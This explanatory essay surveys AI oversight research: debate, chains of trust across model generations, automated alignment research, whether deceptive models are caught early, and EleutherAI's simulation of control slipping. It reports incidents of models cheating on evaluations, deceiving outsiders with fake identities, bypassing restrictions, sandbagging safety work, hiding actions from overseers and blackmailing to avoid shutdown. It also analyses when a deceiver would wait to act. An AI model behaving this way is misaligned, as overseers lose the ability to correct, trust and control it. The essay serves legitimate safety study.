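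Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied similar ideas to AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a complicated board game. To prove directly that White can, an AI would have to show a winning response to everything Black could do, which is far too much for the judge to read. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks at one finished game. If both play perfectly, White wins only if White could force a win from the start.

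Irving and colleagues showed that a debate lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions with a short, checkable proof, which computer scientists believe to be a far smaller class. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge correctly decides the small question left at the end.

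In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. One debater carries out a long task step by step, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements needed doesn't increase with the length of the task. The honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. If the task depends on uncertain human judgements, the theorem also requires that small errors in estimating them have only a limited effect on the result.

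But a dishonest debater could argue for a false conclusion in a hundred steps, and the honest debater could know that at least one step is wrong without being able to say which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to locate the error. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

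None of these theorems limits how far the debaters' abilities can exceed the judge's. Where they apply, a person could judge a debate between two vastly more capable AIs without needing a chain of small steps. But they apply only to questions that break down into parts the judge can assess correctly, and many questions in alignment research may not. The debaters also have to be real opponents, and two copies of a model with the same hidden aim might not expose each other. Finally, the theorems show that a winning honest strategy exists, but training may not find it.

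They also concern whether answers are true, but a deceptively aligned model could argue honestly in every debate until it saw a chance to pursue its own aims. Debate could expose such a model only if the question were about its aims and the opponent could find evidence of them.

### Whether the chain can start

Several commenters under Clymer's post objected that the base case assumes what Clymer needs to show, because an AI that passes the god emperor test is already aligned. One critic raised a similar objection to Clymer's weaker starting point, an AI that people can trust with a year of research. The critic wrote that such an AI would be more like a solution to the alignment problem than something developers already have, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

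An early experiment in training with human feedback came up in the same discussion. A simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than grasping it and the human graders could not tell the difference. The commenter suggested imagining the same thing with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

Clymer agreed that people would have to align some AI without help from an earlier aligned one. But that AI need not be much smarter than people, or do much more work than they can evaluate. Clymer also asked why a model trained to follow instructions on one-year research tasks would stop following them on similar tasks. It might stop if it schemes by default. Clymer thinks this is possible, but finds the evidence too messy to be confident either way.

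Another commenter argued that the similarity between tasks might be misleading. An agent that can do a year of valuable research is probably a general reasoner, because research constantly raises unexpected problems. It could therefore reason about why it is doing the work and what it would do with more power. Its reasons for doing its tasks might change even if the tasks closely resembled the ones in training.

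Clymer's reply makes the base case less demanding but doesn't establish it. The chain has to start with a model that is good enough at research to secure its successor but still worse at deceiving people than they are at detecting deception. If models become good at deception before they become good at that kind of research, there may be no such model.

### Whether trust survives each step

Even if the first model is trustworthy, small losses can add up. One of Clymer's critics supposed that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. It would then have about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and about a 49% chance of surviving 35.

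This calculation assumes that alignment is all or nothing and that a failure at one step is permanent. The critic pointed out that many supporters of step-by-step oversight think alignment develops gradually, as overseers find and remove bad behaviour. On that view, each generation might correct some of the faults it would otherwise pass on.

A simple model shows what this would take. Let *m* be the percentage of tasks on which a model disobeys its instructions. Each new model keeps a fraction *r* of its predecessor's faults, because the overseer misses them, and adds *e* percentage points of new ones:

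next model's *m* = *r* × *m* + *e*

If *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 1, a chain that starts at 20% falls to 11% after one step and 6.5% after two, and eventually settles at 2%. This is the kind of self-correction Clymer hopes for. If the overseer misses 90% of faults, the chain settles at 10%. If it misses all of them, *m* rises by one point each generation.

The critic's other objections are reasons to expect a high *r* or a rising *e*. A method that stops models from making up facts may not help with the next problem, such as flattering users. Computer security may be similar. Engineers keep fixing holes, but new features keep creating more, so software does not get steadily closer to having none. If new capabilities bring new kinds of fault faster than overseers learn to correct them, *m* could rise even in a chain that starts well.

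Deception makes this worse because it affects *r* directly. An overseer may find and correct most ordinary faults but few of those a model hides. The average over all faults could then look good even as hidden faults carried over from each generation to the next.

In Clymer's experience, models that scheme only rarely will usually report one another. Clymer saw this as a reason for optimism about hidden faults, because developers can reduce most of the risk by using an untrusted model as a monitor. This should work as long as scheming stays rare, since a monitor that schemed most of the time would be less likely to report anything.

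### Whether AIs can do the checking

Clymer's critics also asked how anyone would grade an AI's alignment research. People can automatically check whether a program passes its tests, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or helps it avoid oversight. Clymer replied that people wouldn't oversee superintelligent AIs that were building Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, because a slightly weaker superintelligence would do it for them. The outcome would depend on whether that overseer was aligned, which would depend on the overseer before it, and so on back to an AI that people could check.

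This reply depends on each AI in the chain being able to tell good alignment research from bad. An honest overseer could still approve a flawed method. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce seriously misleading evidence of safety even if no AI is scheming, because hard-to-supervise work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. One of them, Irving, helped develop the theory of debate.

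Experiments in 2026 suggest that AIs can already do this research well when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten problems in a small open model. The problems included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again. Depending on the problem, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For deception, which here meant saying something the model knew to be false when under pressure, the figure was 82%. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen.

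Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning automated method was the best of about 150 noisy results. Still, the result is good evidence that this kind of labour will be plentiful and cheap.

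In that experiment, a strong model was fixing much weaker ones, but in a chain of checks the weaker model has to secure the stronger one. Chen and colleagues also tested this by using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, and with around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

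This is probably the closest experiment so far to a single step of the induction, and the result is impressive, but it shows only that a slightly weaker model can correct faults that an audit can measure. Nobody had given the stronger model a hidden aim or trained it to resist correction, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only in tasks that take days to run, while feedback on capability is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a reported result.

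In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the chain's central problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers each method closed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Here too, the researchers could score each method because they had the correct answers.

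Judging research without such a score seems to be much harder for AIs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI-written safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs, all of them cases where a researcher was highly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

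Voting among many copies could make 60% accuracy reliable if their mistakes were largely independent, but Baig and colleagues found mistakes that the copies would probably share. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The weakness may therefore be partly correctable, though 18 pairs are too few to estimate by how much.

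The test has other limitations. A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. People are not very good at grading this kind of research either, which makes it harder to train an AI to do it well.

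Models do much better when judgement leads to a measurable result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human experts to reach the same score. TASTE and *TasteVal* measure different skills, but the contrast fits the other results. The claim that AI labour will keep the overseer ahead is well supported for problems that experiments can settle, but weakly supported where someone has to judge a plan before the outcome is known.

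It can also be hard for people to follow what automated researchers have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when.

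Finally, an AI may put less effort into safety research than its overseers think. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on technically matching tasks presented as capabilities work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes results showing that the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and 16% for the capabilities tasks. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this behaviour in most of the sessions where its researchers first noticed it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no such difference, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks the most likely explanation is excessive caution about tasks that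 looked risky. Whatever the cause, a model that does less on safety than on capabilities in the same number of hours would make detection skill grow more slowly than the labour argument assumes.

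## The case that poor deceivers are caught first

Some researchers expect developers to get a warning before models become better at deceiving than overseers are at detecting deception. They think a model with the wrong aims will try to deceive people while it is still bad at deception. Its developers will then catch it and fix the problem, so a model skilled enough to exploit a weak overseer will never appear, or at least won't come as a surprise.

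### Why honesty might be easier than pretence

Ben Goertzel proposed an early version of this view, the "Value Learning Thesis", in his 2016 reply to Bostrom, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. The thesis is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Goertzel considers an AI that people consistently teach human values through their dealings with it, as its intelligence rises from below human level to human level. The AI has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. He thinks such an AI will very likely come to genuinely act on human values, because having them is a simpler problem than faking them.

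An earlier version of the article, on the website of the think tank IEET, gives several reasons. Webs of lies quickly become complicated. People who live in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt its values. The human brain seems to reuse some of its machinery to simulate other people, which is easier when the two minds value the same things. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that human values are so complex that an arbitrary AI would be unlikely to share them, and Goertzel replied that this complexity also makes them hard to fake.

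Goertzel also drew on an argument by Richard Loosemore. It concerns an AI that correctly stacks blocks, turns off lights and writes a sonnet on request, but proposes to rewire people's brains when asked to maximise human happiness. Loosemore argued that an AI capable of ignoring everything it knew about what people meant would have done so much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks. This is a good argument against an AI that misapplies instructions, but it is weaker against a deceptive one, which could follow all the early instructions perfectly because doing so serves its own aims.

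The condition about spare computing power matters most. A model has to understand what people value to serve them, whether or not it shares those values. Once it understands them, pretending to share them may take only a little extra reasoning, which models that reason at length before answering can do. Goertzel accepted that the thesis might hold for some designs and not others, and expected systems that learn purely from rewards to be too inefficient to matter. Developers now use a lot of reward-based training, though they apply it to models that have already learned from human writing.

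The thesis also applies only up to human level. Beyond that, Goertzel expected an AI's values to keep changing, with each version acceptable to the one before it but perhaps incomprehensible to much earlier ones. This did not worry Goertzel, since human values change too. If each AI checked the next, though, every overseer could honestly approve its successor and people could still dislike the result.

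### The sordid stumble

The *sordid stumble*, the opposite of the treacherous turn, is a more precise version of Goertzel's idea. It holds that an AI without desirable values will reveal this through its behaviour before it can convince people that it has them. This allows for training to go wrong, as long as the failure is visible.

The disagreement is largely about how long AIs will try to deceive before they are able to. In the two-line model, an AI's skill at deceiving overtakes its overseer's skill at detection at a capability of 1840. Suppose each new AI is 100 points more capable than the last and makes one attempt to deceive its overseer. If the attempts start at a capability of 1000, the chance that the overseer misses both of the first two is under 1%. If they start at 1800, the overseer has a 47% chance of missing the first one, and later attempts are harder to catch.

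According to *Treacherous Turn*, which of the two is more likely depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how much easier it is to train reliable ability than reliable alignment. Many kinds of task reward a model for general capability, but few reward it for having exactly the goals people have. To the extent that this is true, a model may become a competent deceiver before it learns those goals.

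For a stumble to protect developers, three things have to happen:

- A model tries to deceive its overseer before it can do so reliably.
- Someone notices the attempt.
- The developers remove the motive, and do not merely teach the model to hide it better.

### Whether a model tries too early

The main reply to the sordid stumble is that a model able to judge its own chances will wait. Suppose it gains *G* if a deception succeeds and loses *L* if the overseer catches it, and that its chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

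*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Lowest chance of success at which the model tries | Share of attempts caught at that level |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Nine times | 90% | 10% |

A model that cheats on a coding test to get a slightly higher score has little to lose, so it may try often and fail often. A model with long-term aims could lose everything if its developers retrained it. Developers would therefore get the fewest warnings about the kind of model they most need to be warned about.

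But a model can misjudge its chance of success. Suppose a cautious model acts only when it estimates that chance at above 90%. Its true chance is 50%, and its estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It would then act on about 2% of occasions, or about 23 times in 1,000, and the overseer would catch about half of those attempts. A widely used model has far more than 1,000 occasions, so even a cautious deceiver might well give itself away. This reasoning fails if the model makes the same estimate every time or allows for its own errors.

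Before a model first tries to deceive them, developers have only its good behaviour to go on. The Alignment Forum entry *context disaster* argues that neither simple mathematics nor an experiment on a weak system can settle whether its outward niceness will carry over to a more powerful version. Developers do rely to some extent on continuity between models. An appendix to an Anthropic risk report discusses Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, partly as evidence against deception that would undermine its evaluations.

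A model could also become good at misleading people without ever going through a clumsy phase. In one toy example, a company accused of manipulating the public promises to fill its news feed with unbiased stories. Readers label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company trains a model to choose stories that they will not call biased. Let *b*(*s*, *θ*) be how biased a reader with beliefs *θ* finds story *s*. Training pushes the model to reduce:

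total perceived bias = sum of *b*(*s*, *θ*) over all readers and days

Choosing fairer stories would reduce this total. But each story also changes the reader's beliefs, so if the total covers a month, the model can reduce it further by changing its readers. It might first find that some people call twenty slanted stories fair if they appear next to one outrageous one. It might then learn which stories shift people's beliefs most, and use them to make other readers as easy to please as the first group. Eventually it could have a way to do this for every reader. The model would not go through an early stage of telling obvious lies, because it learns from labels provided by the people it misleads.

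The same kind of feedback could teach a model to hide its abilities. If readers got angry when they learned that an AI had written convincing articles, the model might learn to write worse ones that were obviously machine-written.

The example is hypothetical, but the simulated hand that only appeared to hold a ball was a small real case of the same problem. Developers could still get a warning by putting the news model in a test world of simulated readers and measuring how the readers' beliefs change. A model that was only following its training signal would have no reason to hold back there, so the manipulation would show. This would not work on a model that recognised the test and knew what its developers were looking for.

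### What models attempted in 2026

Several reports from 2026 describe model misbehavior that people caught. Most of the cases involve rule-breaking, which a model can do without deceiving anyone.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The institute counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results for five models, each with 475 runs:

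| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Chance could easily explain the differences among OpenAI's three models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. A sordid stumble would make misbehaviour visible early on, and skilled waiting would make it disappear later, but the five models are too similar in ability to show either pattern.

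UK AISI used the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. When it asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they mentioned the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding. Some models considered in their reasoning text whether an action would be cheating and then took it. That looks like deliberate rule-breaking, but these models did little to hide it, since they wrote their doubts where an overseer could read them.

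Another set of the institute's tests showed clearer deception. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

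These models deceived outsiders, which does not show that they were trying to deceive their testers. The testers had also provided internet access and turned off some safeguards. They were unsure when the model understood that its actions had real effects. Still, a model that can invent an identity that convinces a stranger has some of the skills it would need to mislead an overseer.

Anthropic's cases from October mostly involve rule-breaking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data and got around limits on their web tools. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, and it calls most of this behaviour "persistence" because Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Search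 Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told the Philadelphia police that it remembered seeing someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. It had been practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so it may not have broken any rule. The police could still have wasted time on the statement if their system had not marked it as spam.

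In one of Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents, a model attacked a real organisation while apparently believing that it had permission. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated the systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. When asked later, it consistently said it had thought its actions were authorised.

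Anthropic's case studies of staged scenarios include agents that concealed things from the people in charge. These agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript while pursuing motives at odds with their instructions. Such cases support the idea that some models try to deceive while people can still catch them. The many cases of models persistently breaking rules to finish a task are much weaker evidence of what a model with more at stake would do, because those models usually have little to lose by trying.

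### Whether anyone notices

Clumsy attempts can still go unnoticed for months. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Another incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. When Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million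 that an automated filter picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that by the time Anthropic found the January incident, it had already tested at least two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and both had caused incidents of their own. In a chain of checks, a delay like this could give a deceptive model time to approve a successor or two. The transcripts were available, but nobody had looked at the right ones, so none of the delay was due to skilful concealment.

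Stored records give overseers a lasting advantage, though. A model has to hide its behaviour from everyone who ever reads the transcript, including stronger overseers that do not exist yet. Anthropic discovered the January case because it could go back and check its records. Such records help if they contain the evidence and developers find it before relying on the model for something they cannot undo.

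### The selection problem

Every case described so far was caught. These cases show that some attempts fail, but not how many succeed. Ten caught attempts could mean there were about 11 in all if the catch rate is 95%, or 200 if it is 5%.

To tell these apart, developers need an independent estimate of the catch rate, which is hard to get for skilled deception. UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating and tested it on examples that people had identified by hand. This test measures how often the monitor misses cheating that a person can find, but it leaves out cheating that neither would recognise. For this reason, the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds and says only that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating.

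The same difficulty affects tests of new safeguards. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic tried its latest measures on the cases in its October report, and they blocked every one. That is a useful minimum standard, but Anthropic had already detected all of those cases without the new measures.

Two independent searches for misbehaviour could be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including any that both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If they mark 30 fish and 10 of the next 30 they catch have marks, the lake holds roughly 90. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its widest search found those three and one more, which would imply a total of about four. But the company designed the widest search after it knew about all four, so the two searches were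 not independent. The method also assumes that all incidents are about equally easy to find, and its estimate leaves out any that no search can detect.

A clean record, like a passed check, is still weak evidence of honesty. Believers in the treacherous turn cannot count the absence of caught deceivers as support for their view, since no deceivers would be caught if none existed.

### Whether the correction removes the motive

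Once developers catch a deceptive model, they can retrain it, which may remove its reason to deceive or teach it to avoid whatever gave it away.

Suppose 100 models are deceptive and an overseer catches 80. The developers retrain those 80 until they pass. If retraining removes the motive in nine cases out of ten, 72 models become honest and eight learn to hide. With the 20 the overseer missed, 28 deceptive models remain. If retraining works in only half, 60 remain. Either way, the overseer sees the number of failures fall from 80 to zero.

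Developers may not know which motive to remove. Anthropic warned in its October report that a model's explanations cannot reliably establish its motives, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). A model that submits a form against instructions might have misunderstood the page, which calls for clearer instructions, or it might have learned that finishing a task matters more than obeying, which calls for different training.

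Anthropic is addressing a likely cause by fixing or removing training environments that reward Claude for getting around restrictions. Some of its other responses only limit the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is sensible, but the model may be just as inclined to try again. Shelving a deceptive model would keep it away from users without correcting whatever in its training made it deceptive, so the next model could have the same fault.

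There is some evidence that retraining improves behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) recalls that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and the assessment found the same kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This roughly matches the sordid stumble's prediction that a model will behave badly in a test, developers will notice and later models will do better.

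After the tests in which Mythos 5 deceived outsiders, Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. If training removed the motive, the early warning worked as its defenders hope, but if the newer models only recognised the test, the warning has become less useful for the next model. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, though a model that has learned to recognise tests in general may behave well in those too.

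## The case that there is no single crossing

A better test may give a developer only a temporary advantage, because later models may learn to recognise it. Some researchers expect deceivers and overseers to keep adapting to each other, with neither gaining a permanent lead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a "deception cycle" in which developers address one form of deception and models then develop new ways around oversight. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), named after the idea in evolutionary biology that a species may have to keep adapting just to hold its place, predicts something similar among language models that interact in the real world. In its experiments, however, models wrote programs that fought one another in a computer game, which is very different from overseeing AI.

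EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this view. David Johnston, its main author, simulated what happens as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. In the simulation, detection and evasion compete throughout, and no single event decides the outcome.

### Two pools of AI labour

The simulation divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct later systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself in the systems it helps to build. EleutherAI measures labour by task, so if a model misbehaves on 5% of its tasks, that 5% belongs to the uncooperative pool. Misbehaviour includes deception and anything else that a thorough audit, carried out later with better methods, would flag.

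Uncooperative labour has two sources. One is accident, which EleutherAI calls *leakage*. People and cooperative AIs sometimes build systems with unintended faults, perhaps because they misunderstood what a training method would teach. Such mistakes are unlikely to make an uncooperative system cooperative. The other source is *self-propagation*, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself. An AI might do this deliberately by shaping training data, or it might happen because new training pipelines reuse much of the old ones.

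Overseers reduce both by finding faults and fixing them. If O_fix is the share of misbehaviour that they have found and fixed, then:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − O_fix) × (leakage + self-propagation)

Some of the labour that a fix intercepts becomes cooperative, as when developers retrain a model, and some is lost, as when a filter blocks a model's output.

The simulation measures progress by the ratio of AI labour to human labour. At *parity* the two are equal, so removing the AI would roughly halve the speed of AI development. EleutherAI estimates that AI now contributes about a fifth as much as people do and will reach parity in about a year.

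### How monitoring and evasion grow

Let *m* stand for monitoring coverage, meaning all the monitors, audits, filters and corrections that cover known kinds of misbehaviour. Let *e* stand for evasion, which includes everything that keeps misbehaviour out of view. The share of misbehaviour that overseers can observe is:

O = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

When *m* equals *e*, overseers observe half of the misbehaviour. This is the closest thing to the crossing point in the simulation, although it covers every overseer and every kind of misbehaviour at once.

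Uncooperative AIs add to *e* by working on ways to avoid detection. But *e* also grows with automation, because larger and more complicated systems have more places where something can go wrong unseen. An assistant that completes a few well-defined tasks is fairly easy to evaluate, but an autonomous research organisation is much harder, even if nothing in it is trying to hide.

Suppose *m* and *e* both start at 100, and AI labour doubles from 100 units to 200. Each new unit of labour adds one unit to *e*, whoever produced it. Over the doubling, the labour would add 100 units to *m* if it were all cooperative, or 200 units to *e* through deliberate evasion if it were all uncooperative. These rates are close to EleutherAI's central estimates, but leave out human labour.

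| Uncooperative share of labour | Added to *m* | Added to *e* by automation | Added to *e* by deliberate evasion | O after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 95 | 100 | 10 | 48% |
| 25% | 75 | 100 | 50 | 41% |

With a 5% share, automation accounts for 100 of the 110 units added to *e*. Overseers almost double their coverage but still observe slightly less than before, even though very few AIs are trying to hide anything.

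### Where the central estimate leads

EleutherAI based its starting values on published measurements where it could. OpenAI, using monitors that read models' reasoning text in real use, reported deception rates of about 4.8% for o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, and in far fewer when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI chose 2.5% as the current rate of observed misbehaviour. It guessed that overseers observe half of all misbehaviour, within a range of 30% to 90%, which puts the true rate at 5%.

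Leakage is harder to measure. EleutherAI assumed that the 5% rate is currently stable and calculated that leakage of about 6% would keep it there. The calculation also depended on how quickly developers fix known problems. Misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic reports halved about every four months. There was almost no evidence about self-propagation, so EleutherAI assumed that uncooperative labour reproduces itself exactly as well as cooperative labour does.

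From this starting point, the uncooperative share of labour rises and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary.

Working through the equations with the central estimates shows why the share stops there. The figures below apply once human labour has become negligible, and after *m* and *e* have had time to adjust to each share:

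| Current uncooperative share | Misbehaviour that overseers observe | Uncooperative share of new labour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 43% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 34% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 31% | 29.6% |

At 10%, new labour is less cooperative than existing labour, so the share keeps rising. At 30%, it is slightly more cooperative, so the share falls back, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, and a small change in the assumptions could easily remove it. In a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston reports that making self-propagation 3–4% more effective leads to full takeover in the simulation. With a 4% increase, the 29.6% in the table becomes 30.4%, and the share keeps rising instead of settling.

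EleutherAI also looked for single changes that would hold the share below 10%:

- leakage at about half the central estimate
- self-propagation about 30% less effective
- about three times as much monitoring, relative to the total effort in AI development
- fixing known problems about six times as fast

Fixing problems faster has limited value by itself, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed. Even an extremely high repair rate leaves the share at about 8%.

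The third change would have the same effect if monitoring turned out to be easier than expected. EleutherAI's central assumption is that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. Johnston had no strong reason for choosing two and would not rule out ten. This ratio is the closest thing in the simulation to the gap between deception skill and detection skill, but it matters less than leakage or self-propagation. By the same equations, raising it from two to three would lift the long-run share to roughly 35%, while a much smaller proportional increase in self-propagation leads to takeover. Deliberate evasion makes up only a small part of *e* while the uncooperative share is low.

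This challenges the other views, which are mostly about which skill grows faster. Developers could have a modest advantage there and still lose ground if they keep producing faulty systems by accident. They could also keep control despite a modest disadvantage if faulty systems rarely pass on their faults.

### How quickly control could slip

On the central path, the uncooperative share reaches 10% about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to pass 20%. Since the central estimates are so uncertain, EleutherAI also ran the simulation hundreds of times with seven of its parameters drawn at random. The share stayed below 10% in the long run in 35% of these runs. Where it ended above 20%, it usually got there sooner than on the central path:

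| Runs that end above 20% | When the share first passes 20% |
|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | Around parity |
| Fastest quarter | Within about five months of parity |
| Median | About 1.4 years after parity |
| Slowest quarter | More than three years after parity |

The dates assume that AI labour doubles every five months. Faster growth would compress the same path into less time.

Nothing special happens at parity, or when overseers begin to miss more than half of all misbehaviour. On the central path, they already miss half on the first day, yet the uncooperative share takes years to become large. EleutherAI concludes that there is no single handover for developers to prepare for. Developers would have to manage the transition for as long as it lasts.

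However, the simulation is smooth partly because Johnston held leakage and self-propagation constant, and EleutherAI acknowledges that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. The results show that control could be lost without a decisive moment, but they are not evidence that a real loss of control would be gradual. The simulation also has a sharp boundary between conditions in which the share settles and conditions in which it grows to takeover. Developers could be on the wrong side of that boundary for years without any event that revealed it.

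### What observed misbehaviour reveals

Developers see only the true rate of misbehaviour multiplied by O. On the central path, the true rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while O falls from a half to about a third. The observed rate rises a little more than threefold, from 2.5% to roughly 8%, so the warning is weaker than it should be but still visible.

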